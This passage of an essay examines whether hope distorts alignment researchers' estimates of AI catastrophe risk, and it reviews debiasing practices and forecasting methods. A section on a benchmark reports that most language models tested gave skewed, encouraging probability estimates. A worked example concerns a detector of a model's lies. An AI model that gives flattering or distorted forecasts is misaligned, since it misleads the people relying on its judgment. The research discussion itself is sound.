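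In a similar example from a 2025 forum discussion, a full-time alignment researcher claimed to be an optimistic person who deeply wanted AGI to be safe and who would be "overjoyed for a year" to find good reason to lower the estimated risk to 10%. Anything below 10% seemed untenable to the researcher, who had become steadily more pessimistic since starting to work on alignment full-time.

Hatfield-Dodds shows that people can be hopeful without thinking the risk is low. But as with Bury's hopeful fans, he might have thought the odds were even worse if he weren't hopeful.

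Statements that seem to support the other side are often just as incomplete. In an interview published in 2019, alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe even without extra intervention by people worried about risk. He expected gradual progress that would let researchers correct problems as they arose. People called him an optimist because of that number, so it can't be independent evidence that he was hopeful. Of those who spoke out in 2026, Jason Wolfe described his fear but gave no probability. Evan Hubinger and Marcus Williams gave estimates, but these would be useful only if we also knew how hopeful each of them was.

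Asking people how hopeful they are is better than inferring it from what they do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes estimates of about 10–25% to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, and notes that they kept developing AI anyway. They may have been hopeful, but a person could also keep building AI because they think competitors will build it anyway, or because it is lucrative.

We couldn't learn how often hope and low estimates go together by collecting more statements, because the people who publish their views aren't a random sample. Someone who feels hopeful and thinks the risk is 1% has little reason to write an essay consoling people who think it is 90%. Someone who does write one has a reason to mention a high estimate, since worried readers might otherwise dismiss the writer as naive. People who aren't hopeful but think the risk is low probably write least of all. To calculate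 a rate, we would need to know how many researchers of each kind there are, including those who say nothing.

People also change their numbers to suit their listeners, sometimes unintentionally. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one contributor describes noticing, after two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high probabilities of transformative AI, that the probabilities they had given for the next ten years were uncharacteristically low. The contributor had felt uneasy about giving honest figures even in a 2020 survey of fellow researchers. If hopeful writers similarly raise their figures for worried readers, published statements could make hope seem to go with higher risk estimates than it really does.

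### Who joins, who stays and who answers

People who think AI is dangerous have more reason to work on making it safe, and people who can stay hopeful may keep at it longer. Either selection effect can make hope correlate with risk estimates, positively or negatively.

Suppose there are 400 people who might work on alignment. Half are hopeful and half aren't. In each half, 100 people put p(doom) at 50% and 100 put it at 5%, so hope is unrelated to the estimates. The averages among those who end up in the field depend on who is missing:

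| Who is missing | Average p(doom), hopeful people | Average p(doom), others |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Everyone who isn't hopeful and thinks the risk is low | 27.5% | 50% |
| Half of those who aren't hopeful and think the risk is high | 27.5% | 20% |

In the second row, people motivated by neither alarm nor hope never join, so hopeful researchers seem to underestimate the risk. In the third row, many of the most discouraged people have given up, so hopeful researchers seem more worried than the others. Hope hasn't changed anyone's estimate in either case. If hope did lower estimates by a few points, departures like those in the third row could hide the effect.

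In the 2025 forum discussion, the alignment researcher claimed that people become more pessimistic as they think more seriously about AI risk, while accepting that people who find AI frightening are more likely to enter the field. The researcher argued that if their fears were unfounded, many of them would have changed their minds after hearing every argument for optimism. A critic replied that people who reject the arguments for AI risk have little reason to publicise their views, so nobody knows how many there are. The critic also thought the same pattern would appear in research on climate change, pandemics and nuclear disarmament, where worried people join and few later stop worrying and leave. A survey of current alignment researchers can't settle the argument because it leaves out people who read the same material but didn't join or stay in the field.

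Psychologists would expect anxious people to be drawn to work on catastrophes, and Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers scored higher on neuroticism than the general population. They found the same among people in effective altruism, a movement that funds and staffs much of the work on AI risk, but men in the movement's own 2018 survey scored lower than the general public. The two surveys recruited people differently, so it is uncertain whether people in the movement are more or less neurotic than the general public. One contributor to the discussion of *EA Survey personality traits in the EA community* notes that personality had only small associations with the causes people prioritised, but thinks that differences from the general public may matter more because they could affect who finds the movement attractive. To tell whether such differences come from who joins or who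 stays, researchers would need to measure people's personalities when they join and find out who leaves.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to respond. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in its 2023 survey, and 2,778 (about 14%) did. In Field's survey, only about 10% of the people he emailed responded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that, after reading the questions, he thought many were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. If other sceptics also refused, the survey missed low estimates, and it may have missed more of them from hopeful people than from others.

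The wording of a survey question can change risk estimates more than hope plausibly could. In one study, members of the public gave a median estimate of existential risk of 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another. The formats differed in whether people answered in percentages or odds and in the example probabilities they saw. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but a comparison of hopeful and unhopeful researchers would still need to use exactly the same question for both groups.

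A low risk estimate can also make a researcher hopeful, so hopeful researchers could report lower risk even if hope had no effect on their estimates and the survey had no selection bias.

### A study that could tell

A better study would follow the same researchers for a year or more and begin by measuring how hopeful they are about alignment specifically. They could rate how strongly they want it to succeed, how often they think about it succeeding, and how much that thought keeps them motivated. None of these questions should ask how likely success is, which rules out Snyder's hope scale. The researchers would also report their general temperament and what they know about AI safety.

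The researchers would estimate p(doom) about a week after answering the questions about hope, so that those questions would be less likely to influence their estimates. They would all answer anonymously and estimate the probability of the same event by the same date. But asking about hope first wouldn't show that the hope came before the estimate, because most of the researchers will have had a rough estimate in mind for years.

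The next step would be to give everyone the same new evidence, such as a set of recent safety results. Participants would say how much more probable each result is if alignment will succeed than if it will fail, then estimate p(doom) again. Suppose two equally knowledgeable researchers both start at 40%, and after reading the results, the hopeful one goes down to 30% and the other to 38%. If this happened across many such pairs, it would suggest that hopeful people weigh evidence more favourably, and their ratings of individual results would show where the difference arose.

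The evidence shown to participants would have to be substantial. Field randomly assigned his participants to read one of four articles, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found no significant effect on their opinions. A few pages of a well-known argument may not move people who have already made up their minds. New results would be more informative because participants couldn't have seen them before.

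Repeating the whole procedure every few months would help separate cause from effect. If hope lowers estimates, people who are more hopeful in March should reduce their p(doom) more by September than others who started with the same estimate. If low estimates produce hope, people with a lower p(doom) in March should become more hopeful by September. Both could be true. Earlier researchers have occasionally followed up with the same people. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, for example, draws on interviews with AI researchers who were asked by email five or six months later whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. They could answer only yes or no, so we can't tell how far anyone's estimate moved or in which direction.

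A study that tracks changes in researchers' estimates can miss distortion that occurred before the study began. If hope lowered a researcher's estimate by 10 points in her first year and has kept it there since, the study will record no change. People just starting to learn about alignment would therefore be the most valuable participants. The study should also keep surveying people who leave the field, or its later results will leave out those who became discouraged and left.

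A survey on this question should also ask about risks unrelated to AI. In AI Impacts' *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) describes a bias in which people make similarly gloomy or cheerful predictions on many separate questions. He finds it suspicious when so many answers agree, given how many plausible futures there are. He says AI Impacts' own survey probably can't test this for safety researchers, because it covered machine learning researchers in general. If hopeful participants gave lower estimates for a severe pandemic and a nuclear war as well as for AI risk, a generally cheerful outlook would be a better explanation than hope about alignment.

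None of this would rule out every alternative explanation, since hopeful researchers might differ from the others in some unmeasured way. The study could address that by randomly assigning half the participants to spend ten minutes a week writing about what a future with aligned AI would mean to them, without giving them any information about how likely it is. The other half would write about something neutral. If the first group became more hopeful and its average p(doom) fell relative to the second group's, the cause would be either the writing exercise or chance. This would come closest to testing the advice to stay hopeful.

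The number of participants needed depends on how strong a link the study is meant to detect. For a correlation of r, an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is close to r itself when r is small. A correlation of 0.2 requires about 194 people, and one of 0.1 requires about 783. With 111 people, as in Field's survey, the smallest correlation that a study could detect this reliably is about 0.26. If researchers' estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a correlation of −0.2 would mean that someone one standard deviation more hopeful than average gave an estimate 5 points lower.

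Recruiting enough people would be difficult. Only 87 of Field's 111 participants reached the final third of a survey that took about 15 minutes. A three-wave study that lost 20% of its participants after each of the first two waves would have to start with about 303 people to finish with 194. At Field's response rate, that would mean inviting about 3,000 researchers. There may not be that many people working on alignment, so the study would probably have to include other machine learning researchers, whose knowledge of AI safety varies much more. Even if it finished with 194 people and found a correlation of zero, the true correlation could plausibly be as strong as −0.14. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, hope could be lowering the estimates of the more hopeful researchers by 3 or 4 points.

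## Which practices keep hope out of forecasts, and do they work?

Researchers can try to protect their own forecasts from hope before such a study is done. People who work on alignment have written a lot of advice on how to do this, mostly for colleagues who expect failure and want to keep working anyway. Psychologists have separately tested ways to make judgments less biased, usually with questions that are much easier to check than whether alignment will succeed.

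The alignment researchers' advice is mainly meant to remove the motive for a high estimate. Someone who can work hard and feel all right while giving a plan a 10% chance has less reason to convince herself that the chance is 30%.

### Separating odds, feelings and effort

In *Fighting without hope*, Akash Wasil asks people to keep track of three things that usually go together. Epistemic hope is thinking a plan is likely to work, emotional hope is feeling good about it, and effort is the time and energy one gives it. In his examples, Alice gives her plan an 80% chance of working, feels good and works hard. Bob and Carol each give theirs less than 10% but work as hard as Alice. Bob is proud of himself and his colleagues for trying, while Carol is frustrated and disappointed.

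The procedure is to describe one's state on all three counts and then look for motivation that doesn't depend on the first. Wasil suggests spending time with people one admires and remembering both concrete examples of good work and that a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can be worth a career. He also suggests asking whether low motivation reflects something about his plan. That could be useful if he has noticed a real problem, but it could also lead him to treat a bad mood as evidence.

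Wasil's "epistemic hope" is closer to optimism, and he claims that people can do without both it and emotional hope. Bob and Carol are invented, like the cancer patients Alan and Bess, so they show only that the combination makes sense. One reader of the post described a less reassuring way of coping. He keeps telling himself that there is still hope of winning, and tries not to question this too much because he expects giving it up would make him miserable. He has kept his hope by leaving his estimate unexamined instead of separating the two.

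Nate Soares, who has led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar distinction in *Conviction without self-deception*. He imagines two swimmers about to start a ten-person race. One knows from past performances that she has a 17% chance of winning, and the other has convinced himself that he will win. Soares thinks the first can be as excited and focused as the second without changing her estimate, because conviction is a feeling and not a prediction, though many people would expect the second to swim harder. When Soares notices himself starting to feel hopeful, he leaves both the feeling and the estimate as they are, rather than suppressing the feeling by reminding himself that he will probably fail.

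Soares compares mood to a gauge with perhaps a dozen settings, far too crude to track the state of a world with billions of people. He advises people to get grimmer when the task in front of them is hard and to relax when they can rest, whatever they think of humanity's prospects. Someone who does this has less reason to treat their mood as evidence about alignment. But Soares says the way to separate feelings from beliefs varies a lot between people, and at least one reader who couldn't do it on command has asked for help.

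The swimmer can look up her 17%, much as Bess could ask her doctors. An alignment researcher has no such figure to look up, so she could sincerely follow the advice and still let hope determine her estimate.

### Death with dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a different goal in April 2022. He thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was close to zero, so doubling it would still leave it close to zero, and people would struggle to stay motivated. He suggested that they aim to help humanity "die with dignity", which he defined as raising the log-odds of survival. (He published the post on April Fools' Day, but a colleague whose explanation he endorsed said that only the title and the final answer were jokes.)

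On a base-2 log-odds scale, a project that doubles the odds of survival adds one bit. That raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%. A researcher can therefore credit a project with the same gain whether she is optimistic or pessimistic, and she doesn't need a high estimate to feel that her work matters. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* argues that aiming to raise the log odds should corrupt people's judgment less than aiming directly at survival would.

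Hope could still distort people's estimates of how much they are contributing. Someone who has accepted a 0.1% chance of survival may take comfort in believing that she has raised the log odds of survival by two bits when she has raised them by a tenth of a bit. A commenter defending the idea of aiming for dignity suggested that people find it easier to judge which of two plans is more dignified than which is more likely to prevent extinction. That may be true, but the commenter offered no evidence for it.

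Yudkowsky also warned against assuming whatever a favourite plan needs. A researcher may reason that her plan works only if AI progress is slow, and that everyone will die if it is fast, so she may as well assume it is slow. Then she does the same with the next problem. If she makes four independent assumptions with a 40% chance each, the world she is planning for has a probability of about 2.6%. Yudkowsky thought this kind of argument could justify at most one such assumption, and that people who reason this way usually don't count how many they have made. Writing down each assumption with its probability would be a simple defence.

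His other remedy, discounting estimates heavily, is harder to recommend. He said that in a field like this, a scheme that at first seems 40% likely to work has no chance in practice, and one that seems certain to him might have a 50% chance. A discount this large would offset a lot of wishful thinking, but it would also make an unbiased forecaster far too pessimistic. Nobody can tell how large the discount should be without a record of how such schemes turned out.

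Some readers of the post found it motivating, and a few said it had persuaded them to work on alignment. Others thought it amounted to giving up. Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the goal of raising the log-odds but proposes another attitude, borrowed from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still save her (her "outs") and plays as though she will draw one. Ladish says the player doesn't deceive herself about her chances, and that hope is compatible with long odds.

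Commenters objected that a Magic player knows what is in her deck. If two of the 40 remaining cards would save her, she has a 5% chance of drawing one next, however much she wants it. Nobody has a list of the ways alignment could succeed, so a researcher may treat a plan as an out because she wants it to be one. Ladish agrees that his approach could encourage people to assume unlikely things because they are comforting, and tells them not to. The psychological experiments support the objection, since wishes affected probability estimates more in contests people had to judge for themselves than in card draws.

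One participant in the debate advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. This is reasonable advice about motivation, because people can tell whether they are still getting up and going to work, but they can't check as directly whether their probability estimates have drifted.

### Believing in a project

In *Believing In*, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, distinguishes predicting that a project will succeed from believing in it. She compares predicting to betting on an outcome the bettor can't affect, and believing in something to backing it on Kickstarter, where the backing helps bring it about. Someone who says she believes in a bakery means she is investing in it and expects the investment to pay off, but she might not be very surprised if it closed.

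Her clearest example is a difficult email. She may aim to finish it in three hours but expect it to take much longer because of interruptions and new confusions. She uses the target to decide how long to spend on each sentence and the prediction to decide whether to promise the email by dinner. *little echo*, a short post on the same distinction, recalls the slogan "I believe that we will win" from an advertisement for the US men's team at the 2014 World Cup. The team did not win, but people could have chanted the slogan while giving the team only a small chance.

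Like Pettit's advice to act as if the odds were better, this lets people guide their effort by something other than their credence. Salamon also offers a test for telling it apart from deception, which is whether a chief executive's encouragement would still work if listeners could see how the executive arrived at it. Suppose the director of an alignment team tells her staff, "We're going to solve this," while privately giving the project a 20% chance. If they would work just as hard after learning about the 20%, she has shown them her commitment, but if they would feel cheated, she has raised their estimates with a forecast she didn't believe.

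Even with this distinction, believing in a project involves predicting that investment in it will do some good. A researcher might correctly give her approach a 10% chance of success and still convince herself that another year of her work would add 2 percentage points when it would add 0.2. Hope would then have distorted her estimate of what her work adds, which matters more than the overall chance of success when she decides how to spend the year.

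Salamon says she learned to separate targets from predictions partly by playing difficult games for about 20 hours, trying as hard as she could to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't. Games are good practice because they give quick results. She asks for reports from more people, especially on how well the method works in teams.

None of these writers reports testing whether the advice makes forecasts more accurate. They rely on introspection, which can easily miss self-deception. Zac Hatfield-Dodds was hopeful and still gave a high estimate of the risk, which shows that a person can do both but not that any technique made the difference.

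The card experiment with sliders provides some indirect support for asking people for their hunches and their estimates separately. Wanting a card affected students' hunches but had no detectable effect on their statistical assessments. Asking for both seems to have let students express the wish in their hunches instead. But these students could count the marked cards, so the result doesn't show that separate questions would protect an estimate that rests on judgment.

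### Paying people to be accurate

Paying people for accuracy is the most obvious way to make them care about it. Krizan and Windschitl compared card and light-flash experiments that encouraged accuracy, through instructions or payment, with ones that didn't.

| Forecast | Encouraged accuracy? | Samples | People | Average effect of wanting the outcome | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
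| Outcome prediction | Yes | 5 | 192 | Odds ratio 2.09 | 1.39 to 3.15 |
| Outcome prediction | No | 7 | 539 | Odds ratio 2.31 | 1.88 to 2.83 |
| Likelihood judgment | Yes | 4 | 122 | g = −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 |
| Likelihood judgment | No | 5 | 236 | g = 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.18 |

If 30% of people predict a card when they don't want it, then 50% predict it when they do in experiments that didn't encourage accuracy (odds ratio 2.31), compared with 47% in experiments that did (odds ratio 2.09). This difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.67), as was the difference for likelihood judgments (p = 0.46). However, the interval for the experiments that encouraged accuracy runs from 37% to 57%, so encouragement could have removed more than half of the bias or made it slightly worse. Krizan and Windschitl say there are too few studies to conclude that incentives don't help.

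In Pruitt and Hoge's light-flash experiment, wanting a flash raised people's probabilities by g = 0.55 when they had no reward for accuracy and by a non-significant 0.35 when they had a cash reward. The reward may have reduced the bias, or the difference may be due to chance. In a 1966 experiment by Paul Slovic, people judged what was in a set of bags, and some were too pessimistic about the contents that would earn them money. This pessimism was especially visible when he also paid them for accuracy, so incentives for accuracy may lead some people to overcorrect.

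These payments were small. In *Is optimism real?*, Simmons and Massey offered National Football League fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of one game. About half the fans predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest predicted a game between two teams they felt neutral about. Even with $50 at stake, a team's fans were much more likely than neutral fans to predict that it would win. The bias was also strong among fans whose answers to follow-up questions suggested that they believed their predictions.

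This makes it less likely that fans are only saying what a loyal supporter should. But even a $50 prize gives a fan no reason to change her prediction if she thinks the game is even. If she gives her team a 45% chance, picking it lowers her expected winnings by $5 with the $50 prize, or by 50 cents with the $5 prize. The prize therefore discourages fans from picking teams they think will lose, but not from guessing wishfully when they have no opinion.

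Researchers can pay for probabilities instead. A common method penalises the squared error, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone whose credence is p and who reports q expects a squared error of

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, and the second is zero only if she reports her actual credence. Honesty therefore maximizes her expected earnings, but small lies cost her little. If she can earn up to $100 and loses $100 times her squared error, saying 70% when she believes 60% lowers her expected earnings by $1.

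This payment rewards her for reporting what she believes. If hope has already raised her credence to 70%, she will expect to earn the most by reporting 70%, and the payment can help only by making her check her reasoning. As with Engelmann's ambiguous patterns, checking more carefully may not help if the evidence stays unclear.

Paying forecasters for accuracy does not work when the question is whether alignment as a whole will succeed. Nobody could collect the money after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so a forecaster who wanted to earn as much as possible would say that success was certain. Payments make sense only for questions whose answers people will live to check, such as whether a safety technique will pass an independent test by next June.

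### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair may reduce bias less than giving them something specific to do. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with opposite findings on whether it deters murder. People tended to find the study that supported their view more convincing. Telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to change this. It worked much better to tell them to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

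Researchers can address uneven scrutiny by asking whether they would have raised the same objections to a result they welcomed. The researcher who moved from 40% to 55% had given three unfavourable results half their proper weight. If she would have raised the same objections to the three favourable results, and she halves the weight of all six, she returns to 40%. She will still respond too weakly when the evidence is one-sided, but hope will no longer determine whether her estimate is too high or too low.

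The experiment measured how convincing people found the studies and how their attitudes changed, not the probabilities they assigned to future events. Its participants also wanted to be right about something they already believed, while a hopeful researcher may want an outcome she doesn't yet expect. The method should carry over if both motives bias people by changing how they scrutinize evidence, but it won't help a researcher who never finds the unwelcome papers.

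In a premortem, a team supposes that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why, which can help the team find considerations it had missed. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people produced more reasons for an event when they were told it had definitely happened than when it was only a possibility. This supports using premortems to find problems, but having more reasons doesn't necessarily make a probability estimate more accurate.

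A premortem mainly addresses one-sided search and the habit of picturing success in detail. It adds detail to the picture of failure, so it could make forecasts too pessimistic. An hour spent imagining failure probably won't do that to a team that has spent a month planning for success. Someone who lies awake imagining catastrophe may need the reverse exercise, which is to suppose that alignment has succeeded and explain how.

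### Past cases and people without a stake

A forecaster can also set aside the details of a plan and ask how often similar plans (the reference class) worked. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students finishing a thesis when they would submit it. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days.

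Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud about other tasks. The participants talked mostly about how the work would go and seldom about how long earlier work had taken. In a further experiment, the optimism disappeared when people had to connect their past experience with the current task. Remembering past tasks was not enough, since people easily explain away old delays as bad luck.

Reference classes could counter the effect of a detailed plan on a forecast, including the small errors that multiply when a plan has many steps. They are little help in estimating the chance of alignment success itself, because no attempt to align a superhuman AI has yet succeeded or failed. A forecaster could compare it with engineering problems that looked hard and were solved, or with cases where a more capable group displaced a less capable one, and hope could easily determine which comparison she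 chose. Reference classes are more useful for smaller questions, such as how often a safety technique that worked on one model has worked on the next.

Buehler and colleagues also asked observers to predict how long other people would take. The observers tended to overestimate the time needed. So a person without a stake may avoid undue optimism and still be wrong, perhaps because she knows less about the work. Doctors predict deaths better than relatives do, but doctors also have training, so this doesn't show that having less at stake helps.

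People with no stake in the outcome are harder to find for alignment, because almost everyone wants to survive, and no panel can supply an estimate free of that wish. But many people have no stake in whether a particular interpretability method works, and they can judge its prospects without its inventor's pride or affection. If hope has added 0.4 to the inventor's log-odds, averaging them equally with those of someone who doesn't share the hope reduces the addition to 0.2, while averaging them with those of an equally hopeful colleague leaves it at 0.4.

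### Training forecasters

The best evidence that ordinary people can learn to forecast better comes from a series of tournaments about world politics, which the US intelligence community funded from 2011. Organisers randomly assigned some participants to a training course that took less than an hour and taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases, among other things. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues, 2016) reports that the trained forecasters' error scores were 6 to 11% lower than those of untrained ones in each of four years.

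The score was based on squared error, so if the untrained group had averaged 0.20, a 10% improvement would put the trained group at 0.18. That is a useful gain from an hour of training, and it lasted for months. But the training combined several techniques, and the score doesn't show which errors the training reduced. Most participants presumably had no strong wishes about whether a given foreign government would fall by June. The tournaments therefore show that training improves forecasts in general, but not whether it reduces desirability bias.

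### Warning a language model

Researchers might also ask a language model for an outside estimate, since it has no family to protect and no career in alignment. But people train these models on human writing and human preferences, so the models may have picked up a tendency to give encouraging answers. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for this in 16 models. They described 60 situations, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. From the two answers, in percentage points, they calculated a score called Skew:

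Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Fourteen models had positive average scores, labeled optimistic, of 4.2 to 16.6 points. Two of Anthropic's larger models had negative averages, labeled pessimistic.

In one of these tests, Cho and Koshiyama tried to debias a single model, GPT-5.4, by warning it that AI systems are often too optimistic and asking it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46%, and they conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the model's 10-point Skew.

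A deeper problem is that Skew only measures whether the two probabilities add up to more or less than 100%, because its formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100. If success and failure each really had a 50% chance, a model that gave success 80% and failure 20% would be far too optimistic, yet it would score zero. A model that gave success 50% and failure 60% would score +10 and count as optimistic, even though its only error was exaggerating the chance of failure. The paper's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15, which counts as pessimistic under the paper's definition. When Cho and Koshiyama looked at the two answers separately, they found that GPT-5.4-mini's positive score came from high estimates of both success and failure.

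So the experiment can't show how optimistic the models were, or what fraction of that optimism the warning removed. The fraction is also doubtful because an average estimate and Skew are different quantities. The experiment does show that a general warning can lower a model's estimates. Such a warning could also lower a person's estimates whether or not they were too high, which is a good reason to prefer questions about specific pieces of evidence.

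When the description included the relevant rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models repeated it. When it didn't, one favourable sentence, such as one about the founder's ten years of experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and one unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. Some of this is justified, because experience is evidence. But if a researcher asks a model for an outside estimate and describes her project hopefully, her own hope could easily inflate the estimate.

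### One forecast, step by step

Suppose a researcher has built a detector that catches a model's lies by looking at patterns inside the model, and she wants to know whether the detector will still work on the next model. She first turns this into a question with a definite answer: will an independent team find, by 30 June 2027, that the detector catches at least 90% of the next model's lies on an agreed test?

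She writes down 65% before discussing her plans for improving the detector, because spending an hour describing how it could succeed might make success seem more likely. She records how hopeful she feels and how much time she plans to spend on the project in separate columns. She uses a number because hope can affect how people interpret words. When Cohen and Wallsten asked people in 1992 what someone else had meant by a word such as "likely", most people's interpretations were more optimistic when the event would win them money than when it would lose them money.

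Next she lists what would lower her estimate. The most useful item is a pilot test on an early version of the next model. She thinks the detector has a 75% chance of passing the test if the detector is going to work, and a 25% chance if it isn't. A pass would therefore multiply her odds by 3 and raise her estimate from 65% to 85%, while a failure would divide her odds by 3 and lower her estimate to 38%. She writes down both figures before the test. She also imagines that it is July 2027 and the detector has failed, and spends ten minutes explaining why.

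Then she looks for an outside estimate and finds that 5 of 12 earlier detectors (42%) kept working on a later model. She shows her data to two people who work on other problems, without telling them her figure, and they estimate 45% and 50%. She knows about one encouraging experiment that had no equivalent in the 12 earlier projects, so she doesn't adopt their 42% success rate, but she can't justify 65% either. She settles on 55% and writes down why.

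In March the detector fails the pilot test. Dividing the odds by 3 lowers her estimate from 55% to 29%. She feels 45% would be fairer because the early version of the model was unusual. But moving from 55% to 45% means dividing the odds by only 1.5, which gives the failure little more than a third of the weight (in log-odds) she had agreed to. If she would also have discounted a pass for the same reason, she can record that reason and use the smaller ratio. Otherwise she should write 29%.

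The evidence for these steps varies a lot:

| Step | How hope could otherwise affect the forecast | Evidence that the step helps |
|---|---|---|
| Record a number before discussing plans | Picturing success makes it seem likelier | Indirect, from the separate assessments and hunches in the card experiment |
| Record hope and effort separately | A high estimate helps her stay motivated | Personal reports only |
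| List what would lower the estimate, and by how much | She questions bad news harder than good news | Experiments on considering the opposite, though agreeing the ratio in advance goes beyond what they tested |
| Imagine that the project has failed | She searches for evidence on one side | People think of more reasons, but the experiment didn't test their probabilities |
| Get an outside estimate and count past cases | Her plan and her pride affect her judgment | Experiments on completion times, and tournament training that included reference classes |
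| Log each change with a reason | She discounts bad news after seeing it | Mostly the arithmetic of updating |

The log might not remove her bias, since the NFL fans were still biased after a season of weekly results. Writing down their reasons and comparing them with the results might have helped the fans, but nobody tested that.

Keeping a log of many forecasts would also let the researcher check her calibration. If she gives 40 events a 70% chance, about 28 of them should happen. If only 22 do, she has probably been too optimistic, because a calibrated forecaster would see 22 or fewer only about 3% of the time, assuming the events are independent. Smaller biases take many more forecasts to detect. With a bias of 5 percentage points, she would need about 340 such forecasts for the expected shortfall to reach even two standard errors.

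She could then use this record to adjust her credence in alignment success, which she can't check directly. If her 70% forecasts about safety techniques come true 55% of the time, she has been overstating their log-odds by about 0.65. The same correction would lower a 60% credence in alignment success to 44%. How much of this correction she should apply depends on why the smaller forecasts were too high. If she was too fond of her own detectors, the error may have little effect on her forecasts about the whole field. If she has tended to dismiss failed tests no matter who ran them, that habit has probably raised her estimate of alignment success too.
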